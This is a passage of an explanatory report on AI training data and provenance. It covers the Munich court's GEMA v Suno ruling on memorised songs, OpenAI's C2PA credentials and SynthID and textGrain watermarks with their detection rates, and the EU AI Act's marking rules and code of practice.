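Suno objected mainly to the second step, arguing that the syllables and stresses of lyrics largely determine a melody's rhythm and outline. The court accepted that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat. But a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance tune, in any key and to any sequence of notes.

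The court also cited a study of Suno by Roh and colleagues, who used nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound of a song's real words. Suno still produced music very close to the original. The nonsense kept the rhyme and cadence of the real lyrics, so the study does not rule out some influence from rhythm, but the result makes it hard to argue that the words' meaning supplied the melody.

The court called GEMA's prompts "simple and open-ended". The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* questions this description, because the prompts included the full lyrics and title, which leave little doubt about which song the user wants. Both views can be right, since the prompts identified the song but did not contain its tune, which had to come from somewhere else. The Decoder's objection matters more for estimating how often ordinary users would receive such outputs,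 since most people who want a new song would not enter the lyrics of a famous one.

Suno also argued that its parameters held only learned patterns and were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had not claimed that the models stored everything. A limit just below 1% would still leave room for thousands of songs out of every million. Famous songs are likely candidates for memorisation because researchers suspect that models mainly memorise items that recur in the training data, and Suno told the court that training data can include several versions of a work.

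### Chance and the choice of outputs

Suno's generator makes two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA's 338 prompts should have produced 676 recordings, from which it chose six. The court reasoned that entering an identical prompt again does not steer the model, because neither the input nor the parameters change. That is correct, but choosing the closest match from many attempts still makes a coincidence more likely. If each recording has a probability *p* of matching by chance, the probability of at least one match among *n* recordings is:

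1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For "Atemlos", *n* would be 352. If the match were a short musical phrase with a 1 in 1,000 probability of occurring by chance, the probability of finding it at least once would be about 30%, so one match would prove little. If the match covered most of a song and had a probability of one in a billion, 352 attempts would raise that only to about one in 2.8 million. These probabilities are invented, but they show why GEMA's choice of outputs barely weakens the finding of memorisation, since the matches were far too long to be explained by chance.

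The selection doesn't show how often Suno reproduced each song. The chosen recording of "Atemlos" could have been the only close match among 352 or one of hundreds.

A researcher could test Suno's explanation more directly by entering, as a control, the lyrics, titles and styles of unreleased songs and comparing the outputs with the real melodies. If those outputs were also close, the prompts would explain the resemblance, but memorisation would be the better explanation if only the outputs for songs in the training data were close.

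### The burden of proof

GEMA argued that the outputs were enough to presume memorisation and that Suno should have to explain them, because only Suno could examine its models. LG München I found memorisation without applying a formal presumption. It weighed the evidence as a whole, as German civil courts do, and was convinced.

In practice, Suno's lack of a good explanation still counted against it. The court noted that Suno had not described any plausible alternative way the outputs could have arisen, and it declined to appoint an expert to examine whether the songs were in the models. This decision is more questionable than its refusal to appoint one on recognisability, because average listeners cannot judge how a model works. An expert with access to the models could have measured how confidently they predicted each part of a song, a method the court mentioned. The results would have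 supported GEMA's case if confidence was high, or given Suno a counterargument if it was low.

### Training, storage and output

The court treated Suno's conduct as several separate acts, in two countries and under two legal systems.

| Act | Place and law | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs to train the models | United States | Infringement, not excused by fair use |
| Keeping the songs in the models' parameters | Germany | Infringement, not excused by the exception for text and data mining |
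| Offering the models and the music generator | Germany | Infringement of a general right to communicate works to the public |
| Producing the outputs | Germany | Unlawful copies of altered versions, also communicated to the public |

The finding on storage applied to Germany because Suno kept its models on servers there to serve nearby users quickly. EU law defines copying broadly, and German courts ask whether a physical object holds the work in a form people can perceive, if necessary with a device. The court compared the models to an MP3 file, which leaves out details people can't hear, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. Suno objected that no "parameter player" exists, but the court found that Suno's own music generator was enough to make the songs audible.

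The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available for people to access whenever they chose, because a user might need up to 176 attempts at prompting Suno and GEMA had not submitted the other outputs that it said were infringing. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public, for which the court required only that access be possible. A finding that a model contains a song therefore does not establish that users can reliably retrieve it.

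Suno also argued that GEMA was responsible for the outputs because its staff had written the prompts. The court held Suno responsible because the company had chosen the training data, designed the models and caused the memorisation. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the judges attributed the outputs to "systemic causes" and not to the user.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs in these ways. For four of them, it also ordered the company to disclose its revenue and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated. For the other two, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", GEMA asked only for an order to stop, because one of the three co-writers had not signed its agreement on AI. The court did not set a payment for each output or divide Suno's revenue according to each song's influence.

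### Why the exceptions did not apply

An exception in EU and German copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends. The Munich court accepted that this exception can cover copies made while preparing training data, but found that it does not cover copies that remain in a finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works.

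Suno also failed the exception's lawful access requirement, because it had bypassed the rolling cipher. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* notes that this ground is independent of the reasoning about memorisation. A developer with lawful access to the recordings could still lose if its model memorised them.

The training took place in the United States, so the court applied American law to it. A Munich court could hear that claim because German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in the same court. Lawmakers originally had travelling concert promoters in mind when they wrote this rule. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that other rights holders can't use it, so a songwriter suing alone would probably have to bring such a claim elsewhere.

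Fair use is an American defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The Munich court decided all four factors against Suno. Suno cited two American cases, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, in which judges had accepted AI training as fair use. King (2026) reports that the court distinguished these cases because their training materials had largely not reached users through the outputs. Suno's outputs were substantially similar to the original songs and could compete with them. The court also considered that Suno had obtained the recordings unlawfully.

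The Decoder observes that this distinction is narrower than it sounds. GEMA had proved reproduction, which the American claimants had not done. The Munich court did not find that music models memorise works but text models do not. American courts do not have to follow a German court's reading of fair use and could reach a different result on the same evidence.

The court therefore relied on the outputs for its finding of memorisation, for one of its two grounds for rejecting the data mining exception, and for much of its reasoning on fair use. Morrison Foerster expects the description of the prompts as simple and open-ended to be a focus of any appeal. If an appeal court decided that the prompts had produced the resemblance, most of these findings would be in doubt, though Suno would still have to answer for how it obtained the recordings.

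On the day of the ruling, Suno said it would explore all its options, including an appeal. The judgment was not yet final on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons. A case before the EU's Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, could also affect the outcome by clarifying what counts as a copy and how far the data mining exception extends.

### Lyrics and photographs

The same chamber of the Munich court had already ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025, in a case where ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs as text. The editors' headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) state that a court can establish memorisation by comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt, and that memorised text in a model is a copy. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out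 a chance match because the lyrics were long and complex. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

The legal reasoning in the two cases is much the same, but the switch from lyrics to music affected the evidence. A court can compare lyrics word for word, whereas the judges in the Suno case had to decide whether altered notes, chords and rhythms still amounted to the same composition. The switch also affected which prompts were useful. GEMA could prompt Suno with the full lyrics because it was testing for the music. Getting the lyrics back from ChatGPT after such a prompt would have proved nothing, because the model could have copied them from the prompt.

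In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025, the English High Court reached a different result for an image generator. Simmons & Simmons report that the court found no memorisation in that model. It also held that the model was not an "infringing copy", so importing it into the United Kingdom did not breach copyright rules on imports. The Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 10 November 2026.

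The difference in facts could explain much of the disagreement between the English and German courts. The Munich court found six recognisable songs in Suno's outputs and concluded that the models contained them. A court that finds no memorisation lacks that basis for calling a model a copy. The legal questions also differed, because the English court applied a British statute's definition of an infringing copy, while the Munich court applied the EU's broad definition of reproduction. An English court might therefore reject the comparison with an MP3 file even for a model that had memorised a work, though the finding on Getty's facts does not settle that question.

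The fact that Getty's case concerned pictures is a less convincing explanation. The Munich court noted that researchers accept a very small difference between the pixels of an output and those of a training image as evidence of memorisation. Image generators can reproduce training pictures almost exactly, though they rarely do. Investigators measure a match differently for pictures than for melodies, but a model's parameters can retain either.

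### What a match can and cannot identify

The comparison in the Suno case identified a source without an influence score, retraining or access to the parameters. It also works when the training data contain many recordings of one song. A leave-one-out test can fail in that situation, as with the seven performances of the waltz.

But the comparison can't identify which of those recordings the model used. That did not matter to GEMA, which represented the composers, but it would matter to a record label that owned only one of the recordings. To make a similar claim, the label would need to show that the output reproduced something distinctive from its own version, such as an unusual instrumental solo or a mistake by the singer.

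The method is of little use when an output resembles no particular work. A listener who compared the tune in the ferry advertisement with each of the folk dances that shaped it would find no match. Copyright would probably not help the dances' composers either, because the Munich court excluded basic musical techniques, very simple sequences of notes and familiar rhythms from protection.

The Decoder argues that focusing on similar outputs may eventually prove unproductive, since people rarely use a music generator to recreate an existing song. It says the more important question is whether Suno could train on the music without permission. The Munich court answered that question for six songs that Suno's models had reproduced. A musician whose songs Suno used for training but never recognisably reproduced would lack the evidence that defeated Suno's main defences, and might have to base a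 claim on how the company obtained the recordings.

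## OpenAI's watermarks and signed records for images, sound and text

GEMA knew that Suno had made the recordings in its case because GEMA's own staff had entered the prompts. Someone who finds a picture or a voice recording online has to work out which system made it. Developers can make this easier by marking their outputs. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark: a signed record attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the content.

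### The rollout from 2024 to October 2026

In 2024, OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images. These are signed metadata that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. On 19 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added a second mark, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark SynthID, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API for outside developers. It also released a preview of a public tool to check for such marks. On 31 July, it extended SynthID to audio and let developers run the same checks from their own software.

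Text followed on 5 October, in response to the EU's AI Act, with OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would get the watermark over the following weeks, while API customers anywhere could switch it on. Because of the risk of errors, OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to the textGrain detector. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

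The public checker now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and looks for signs that a file was "processed by" OpenAI's tools. That wording covers edited files as well as generated ones. If a user uploads a photograph and asks ChatGPT to remove a lamp post, the result may carry OpenAI's marks even though nearly all of the picture comes from the original photograph.

### How a signed record works

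The C2PA standard calls each signed record a manifest. When a generator that follows the standard makes a picture of a lighthouse, its software builds the manifest in four steps:

1. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel.
2. It writes a set of statements. One contains the hash, and another lists actions, such as creating the picture with a generative model.
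3. It puts hashes of all these statements into a summary called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the company's private key and adds a certificate that links the matching public key to the company.

The software then stores the manifest in the file, usually in the image header, as InfoQ (2026) notes.

A checker recomputes the hashes, tests the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* lists four possible results: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. Under the C2PA standard, a valid manifest has correct hashes and a correct signature, and a trusted one also has a certificate from a recognised authority. If someone repaints the lighthouse in the image and leaves the old manifest in place, the hash no longer matches and the manifest becomes invalid.

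An editing program that supports the standard keeps the old manifest and adds a new one, which lists the earlier file as an ingredient and records edits such as cropping or adding a caption. A collage can have many ingredients, each with its own history. Software can also list a file as an input to an AI model, so an app could record that the ferry owner's photograph was used to make an advertisement. These lists cover only files that the software handled and recorded, so they do not include the pictures in a generator's training set.

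A signature proves who signed the statements, but not that they are true. A camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated picture. OpenAI warns on its help page that a match in its checker does not confirm that an image is accurate, unedited or legally owned.

Forging OpenAI's signature would require its private key, but removing a manifest takes no skill. People often do it by accident when they take a screenshot of a picture, resize it or convert it to another format.

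### Hiding a mark in pixels and sound

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. OpenAI does not explain how SynthID works internally, but a simpler, older type of watermark shows the principle. Suppose the software has a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of a picture's million pixels. It makes each +1 pixel one unit brighter, on a scale of 0 to 255, and each −1 pixel one unit darker. Nobody can see the difference. To look for the mark, a detector calculates:

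score = (1/N) · Σ_i s_i · y_i

Here N is the number of pixels, s_i is the pattern's value at pixel *i*, and y_i is that pixel's brightness minus the picture's average. Without the mark, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the score is close to 0. The mark adds 1 to the sum at every pixel, which raises the score to about 1. If brightness typically varies by 50 units in a picture of a million pixels, chance moves the score by only about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05, which is far too little to explain a score of 1.

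The mark is spread over the whole picture, so a crop that keeps a tenth of the pixels would still contain plenty of evidence of it. But the detector must align its pattern with the pixels, and resizing or rotating the picture makes this harder. Developers therefore often train two neural networks together, one to add a mark and one to read it after such changes.

The same approach works for sound. Software can turn a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. It can then add a faint pattern to the chart and convert it back into sound.

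A watermark usually holds much less information than a manifest. OpenAI's API can return the model and the time of generation with a SynthID match, but either field may be empty. The guide's sample result for one image shows a trusted manifest but no SynthID watermark, so developers have to read the two results separately.

### A watermark made of word choices

textGrain adds no hidden characters or extra spaces. Its signal consists of small shifts in the probabilities of words. In 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview in a Chinese science newspaper, textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, gives a simplified example. A model is completing the sentence "The weather today is very…" and gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of the possible secret keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all the keys, the two words remain equally likely.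 But a detector with the right key can work out which word the software favoured at each point and check whether the text follows those preferences more often than chance would allow.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the full procedure. For each new token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into blocks. It also fills a table with pseudorandom scores, with one row for each block and *m* columns. It then picks a column and favours the blocks with high scores in it:

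probability of word *w* = m · π(b, j) · P_w / P_b

P_w is the model's own probability for the word, and P_b is the total probability of the word's block, *b*. The software chooses π(b, j), the joint probability of block *b* and column *j*, so that averaging over the columns gives back the model's own probabilities. In the weather example, each word is its own block and there are two columns. If π is 0.35 for "warm" in the chosen column, the probability of "warm" becomes 2 × 0.35 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.7.

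Stronger shifts are easier to detect but leave less randomness in the model's word choices. If the key fixed every word, the model could give identical answers to the same prompt. textGrain therefore limits how much entropy, or unpredictability, the watermark may use up. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark in the example uses up 12% of the entropy.

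To check a passage, the detector rebuilds the tables and adds up the scores of the words that appear:

T = −Σ_t log(1 − Y_t)

Y_t is the score for token *t*, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In text without the watermark, every value of Y_t is equally likely, and each token adds 1 to the total on average. A 400-token passage would therefore total about 400, and would exceed 448 about 1% of the time. If watermarked tokens added 1.2 on average (an invented figure), the passage would total about 480 and the detector would flag it.

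Changing one token also spoils the scores of tokens after it, because each table depends on the preceding text. If each table depended on the previous two tokens, one change would spoil three scores. Changing 10% of the tokens at random would leave the signal in about 73% of them and reduce the total score to 458. Changing 25% would leave it in 42% and reduce the total to 434, which is below the threshold.

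The watermark also needs text that can be worded in more than one way. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying, where any answer other than "To be, or not to be" would be wrong.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain is harder to detect than Gumbel-max, an older watermark in which the key fully determines each word. In their analysis, a text has *n* tokens, of which a share n^(−p) keep their signal after editing. At each token, the model gives a probability of about n^(−q) to everything except the likeliest word. As texts get longer, detection is possible under these conditions:

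textGrain: p + q < 1/2

Gumbel-max: 2p + q < 1

If p and q are both 0.3, the left sides are 0.6 and 0.9, so only the Gumbel-max watermark is detectable. In a text of 10,000 tokens, this means that 6% of the tokens keep their signal and the model gives its most likely next word a probability of about 94%. The result describes what happens as texts get ever longer and doesn't give a cut-off for a single essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the weakness to textGrain's fixed number of columns rather than its limit on lost entropy. They show that adding columns as texts get longer can make the watermark easier to detect.

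### Published error rates

OpenAI has published error rates for text, but its provenance pages give none for images or audio. The help page describes errors in identifying images as rare, without a figure. Researchers have tested other audio watermarks. *DualMark* reports results for one, AudioSeal, on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked clips, and its accuracy figures imply no false positives. Mistral, a French AI company, tested its own text watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The textGrain figures come from Rijo and 樊, who report OpenAI's own tests.

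| Mark | Test | Marked items detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's marks in images | None published by OpenAI | No figure | No figure |
| SynthID in OpenAI's audio | None published by OpenAI | No figure | No figure |
| AudioSeal | Generated music from a small open model | 94.7% | 0 of 1,000 |
| textGrain | 200 tokens on psychology | About 80% | 1% target |
| textGrain | 400 tokens on psychology | About 95% | 1% target |
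| textGrain | 400 tokens, before editing | 92% | 1% target |
| textGrain | 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% | 1% target |
| textGrain | 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% | 1% target |
| Mistral's Keyrings | 256 tokens | 91–95% | 0.1% target |

OpenAI also found that detection rates were much lower for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word an answer. OpenAI compared textGrain with SynthID for text, Mistral compared Keyrings with both, and each company reported that its own watermark did at least as well as its rivals. Mistral's figures look stronger because it detected more with a stricter limit on false positives, but a fair ranking would need an independent test on the same texts.

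Even with a low false-positive rate, many of a detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and 50 carry the watermark. At a detection rate of 95%, the detector would flag about 48 of the watermarked essays and about 10 of the other 950. If students had replaced a quarter of the words in the watermarked essays, it would flag only 8 or 9 of them and the same 10 or so others, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

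As Li points out about textGrain, a correct flag doesn't show how much of a text came from a model, either. Anthropic is similarly cautious about the watermark in text from its model Claude. CREATe, a British copyright research centre, quotes the company as saying a match indicates only that Claude "may have" processed the content.

### A filmed ferry with a generated voice

Suppose the ferry owner, who lives in the EU, films a real ferry with a phone and adds a voiceover from OpenAI's speech tool. ChatGPT writes a caption, "The first boat leaves at nine every morning", which the owner changes to "First boat at nine, every day". A video editor combines the three parts into a twenty-second clip.

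| Part | Mark when made | What may remain in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | None, or a signed manifest if the phone supports C2PA | The manifest, if the video editor keeps it |
| Voice | SynthID | The watermark, if it survives mixing and compression |
| Caption | textGrain, if the owner's account is eligible | No usable signal, because the caption is far too short |

OpenAI's checking API accepts images and up to 60 seconds of audio but not video, so the owner would have to submit the soundtrack and a still frame separately. For the soundtrack, it should report a SynthID watermark if enough of the signal remains. This would show that an OpenAI tool had processed at least some of the sound. For the frame, it would report no OpenAI credentials and no watermark. That result would be correct for real footage, but it would not prove the footage was real.

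The caption is now part of the picture, so a text detector could read it only after someone retyped it. If ChatGPT had written a long script for the voiceover, the textGrain signal would lie in the words themselves, and a careful transcript could restore it. A forty-word script is only about 53 tokens, which is much too short for this to work reliably.

What survives export depends on the software. A video editor that supports C2PA can write a new manifest that lists the footage and the voice file as ingredients and the caption as an edit. The voice file would have no manifest of its own, because OpenAI marks audio only with SynthID. Another editor might discard the manifest, and so might a website when the owner uploads the clip.

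Re-encoding can also weaken a watermark, and how much depends on the watermark and the change. In tests of DualMark's audio watermark, a common form of compression lowered the detection rate from 94.2% to 92.8%, while added white noise lowered it to 78%. OpenAI has not published comparable results for SynthID in speech.

If a checker finds no signal in a clip, a person may have filmed it or a generator may have made it. OpenAI's tools could have made it before the company introduced the marks, or later editing could have destroyed them. Another company's generator could have made it with marks that the checker can't read, or with none. Because the checker gives the same result in all these cases, OpenAI tells developers not to treat that result as proof that a person made the content. A real photograph also gives these checkers no signal unless a camera or an editing program has signed it.

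### Which checkers read which marks

Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, after more than a year of limited access. The tool checks images, video and audio for SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos with SynthID (ICTjournal, 2026, *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA*).

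Google's detector accepts the ferry clip as a single file and might find the watermark in the voice. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows that the label for a Google-made clip reads "This media was made with Google AI." If a similar label appeared on the ferry clip, viewers might wrongly conclude that the ferry was generated too.

Mistral released its own marking and detection tools on 2 December 2026. It signs files according to the C2PA standard and adds a watermark to text. Mistral says in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* that third-party tools can read the signed metadata. The text watermark depends on secret keys, so other companies can't detect it without Mistral's help. Mistral also warns that its detector may flag a whole document when a model wrote only part of it.

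| Checker | Marks it can identify | Media |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public checker | OpenAI's Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID watermarks from Google and its partners | Images, video, audio |
| Mistral's checker | Mistral's signed metadata and text watermark | Text and supported files |

A study for the European Commission (2026) defines interoperability as the feasibility of one detection method that works across providers and technologies. Signed metadata comes closest, because any program that follows the standard can read it. Only companies that use SynthID share a watermark, and detection between them does not always work in both directions. Google's detector can identify a picture from OpenAI, but OpenAI's checker reports nothing for a picture from Google.

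Users also need to read more than the main result from OpenAI's API. The API counts only OpenAI's credentials, so the main result for a picture with Mistral's signature will be "not detected", but a separate field can still name Mistral as the issuer.

Text watermarks are the least interoperable. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID, according to Information Age, but Google's public detector does not accept text. Companies have a reason to keep their detectors private, because people could learn to remove or imitate a watermark by running repeated checks. An imitated watermark could make a genuine photograph or a person's own essay look generated. Public detectors reduce this risk by limiting use. Google, for example, bars bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Even so, CREATe reports that a developer has already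 released a tool that he says removes Claude's text watermark.

A mark may also identify a service rather than a model. Mistral marks the output of other companies' models when people use them in its assistant, Vibe, so a Mistral watermark doesn't prove that a Mistral model wrote the text. These marks also don't name the user. OpenAI warns developers not to infer a person, an account or a prompt from a result, and InfoQ reports that Claude's watermark contains no customer identity.

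### Identifying a generator without marks

When a file has no readable mark, investigators can look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) describes software that does this for video. It rounds the colours in each frame at several levels of coarseness, keeps the fine detail that the rounding removes, and measures how this detail changes from one frame to the next. A video encoder turns the result into an embedding, and the software looks for the most similar video in a reference collection from known sources.

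The traces can differ even when the videos show the same scene. Videos from the generator Pika often had odd fluctuations in background colour, while those from ModelScope had visible blocks of pixels. An investigator can cover a new generator by adding some of its videos to the collection, without further training.

The test used real videos and videos from eight generators, with a small number of reference videos for each source. The closest match came from the correct source 32.8% of the time on average, compared with about 11% for random guessing among the nine sources and 29.5% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 56.3% for one generator but 11.6% for Pika. For real videos it was 8.5%, so most of them were closest to a generated video. An investigator could use the method to pick a generator to look into, but it is far too inaccurate to support an accusation.

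### DualMark and the source of the training data

Software can easily add an ordinary mark because the company already knows its own name, which model made the output and when. The company doesn't know which training works shaped a particular output, so the mark can't list them. Identifying those works would require influence estimates like the ones researchers have developed for pictures, music and video.

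*DualMark* attempts to put both the model and the source of the training data into generated audio. Each gets a code of seven binary digits. The researchers added both codes to the spectrograms of 1,000 music clips and trained an open audio generator, AudioLDM, further on the marked clips. They also penalised the generator when a decoder could not read the codes in its output:

total loss = diffusion loss + 0.1 × watermark loss

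The generator therefore learned to produce the marks along with the music. Without the penalty, the decoder found almost none of them. For models that people can download, this design has an advantage over separate watermarking software such as AudioSeal. A user can switch that software off, which reduces the detection rate to zero, but DualMark's codes come from the generator's own parameters.

The decoder recognised 94.2% of marked clips as marked and identified the correct training source for 83.6%. White noise reduced the second figure to 59.5%. The test compared marked clips with unmarked ones, so it doesn't show how well the decoder would distinguish many marked models from one another.

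The "training sources" were ten genres, such as blues and jazz, not individual recordings or artists. Each clip's text prompt also named its genre, so the generator could have learned to add the jazz code whenever a prompt asked for jazz, whichever recordings had shaped the music. The researchers did not remove any clips and retrain the generator to check whether the code matched a real influence.

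Seven binary digits allow only 128 codes, fewer than the number of clips in this small collection. Longer codes could give every recording its own number, but the generator would still have to select which number to put in a new song, and no single number would be correct for a tune that draws on hundreds of folk dances.

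## The EU rules on marking outputs and describing training data

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires providers of generative AI in the EU to mark their outputs. OpenAI and Google began marking images before the law required it. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data.

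### Who has to mark an output

The provider of an AI system must mark the system's outputs. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Companies outside the EU are also providers if people use their systems' output in the EU. The company behind the ferry owner's app is therefore a provider even if it sends every request to other companies' models. It can rely on the marks those companies add, but it is still responsible for the result.

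Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and ensure that a detector can recognise them as synthetic. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A weaker watermark may therefore be acceptable for a paragraph of text than for a photograph.

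According to the Commission, the marking requirement does not cover source code, very short strings of characters or output that only other machines will read. The Act also exempts legally authorised uses for investigating crime, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems that assist with standard editing. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists examples from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

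| Medium | Exempt as standard editing | Needs a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising or translating |
| Images | Removing dust spots or red eye | Removing, replacing or adding an object or person |
| Audio | Reducing noise | Imitating a specific person's voice |
| Video | Limited stabilisation | Showing realistic events that never happened |

In these examples, the duty applies when the meaning changes, regardless of how much of the file a model produced. Software that removes noise may recompute an entire recording without triggering the duty. Removing a lamp post from a photograph triggers it, even if very little of the picture changes.

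### Deepfakes and published text

Deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, have a separate duty to tell viewers or listeners when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist.

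A deepfake doesn't have to show a person. If passengers would take the ferry advertisement for real footage, the owner probably has to label it. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool when they first see the clip, so an invisible watermark isn't enough. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun doesn't have to label it, since the Act does not treat personal use as deployment.

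The rule is lighter for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. Their makers still have to disclose a deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission also considers what the audience expects, so special effects in a film are unlikely to count as deepfakes.

Deployers must label generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and even then they are exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Orrick notes that advertising text generally falls outside this rule unless it informs the public about something like health or consumer safety. The ferry owner could therefore publish a generated timetable slogan without a label, while the app's provider might still have to mark the video that contains it.

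### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market, so that they could adapt without disruption. The extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes.

The maximum fine for breaking the marking rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT.

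Nobody has to go back and label content generated before 2 August 2026, so older unmarked pictures and recordings will stay in circulation.

### What the code of practice asks for

The Act does not prescribe a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's general requirements into steps that companies can sign up to. For most media, it calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither alone currently meets all four legal requirements.

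| Output | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes | Public and usually free |
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Yes | Yes, unless very short | Public and usually free |
| Chat text over 200 tokens | No | Yes | May be limited to experts |
| Chat text under 200 tokens | No | No | None needed |

The code does not name a metadata standard. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA meets the description.

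The 200-token threshold is optimistic, since OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of watermarked passages of that length. The code acknowledges that text watermarks are less reliable and lets companies withhold text detectors from the public until better ones exist. It sets no maximum error rate for any medium. Signatories test their own marks until the field agrees on benchmarks, and the authorities can review the results.

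The code covers "any combination" of the four media and applies the measures that fit each one. It has no separate rule for a video with sound. A provider could watermark only the frames of the ferry advertisement and argue that it had marked the video, but anyone who extracted the voiceover would have an unmarked recording, so marking both tracks would be safer. The forty-word script is too short to need a watermark as text, but once the app draws it on the screen as captions, it becomes part of the marked picture.

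The signed metadata must state whether a system generated or manipulated the content. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage companies to add the system's name, the provider's name and the kind of edit. The model's version number is also optional. A mark can therefore satisfy the code without revealing which model made a file, although the certificate behind the signature will often identify the company.

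Signatories must also make their best efforts to keep the metadata on files that users upload, which helps with tracing inputs. If the freelance photographer's picture of the ferry carried a signed record, the app should try to preserve it in the advertisement. But the code doesn't require companies to log prompts, so there may be no record of what the owner asked for.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together to some extent. They can route queries to one another's detectors, run a shared one, or mark the content with a public "signpost" showing which detector to use. OpenAI's checker now finds nothing in a picture generated by Google's models, and this should happen less often once detectors are linked.

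Deployers who sign the code agree to use an EU icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. A deepfake video needs the icon or label at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer. In user tests, people understood the icon better when it included the word "modified".

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, commented on the second draft of the code and asked for stronger rules on privacy, chains of provenance, open-weight models and public reporting. Privacy can conflict with the other aims, because a detailed record of a file's history might expose the person who made the file. The final code encourages richer metadata but asks companies to leave out sensitive information.

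### The code's status

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, and the Commission promises signatories legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. But the Digital Omnibus describes the legal effect of such codes as limited and says that they create no presumption of conformity, so a signatory whose watermark fails in practice could still be breaking the law.

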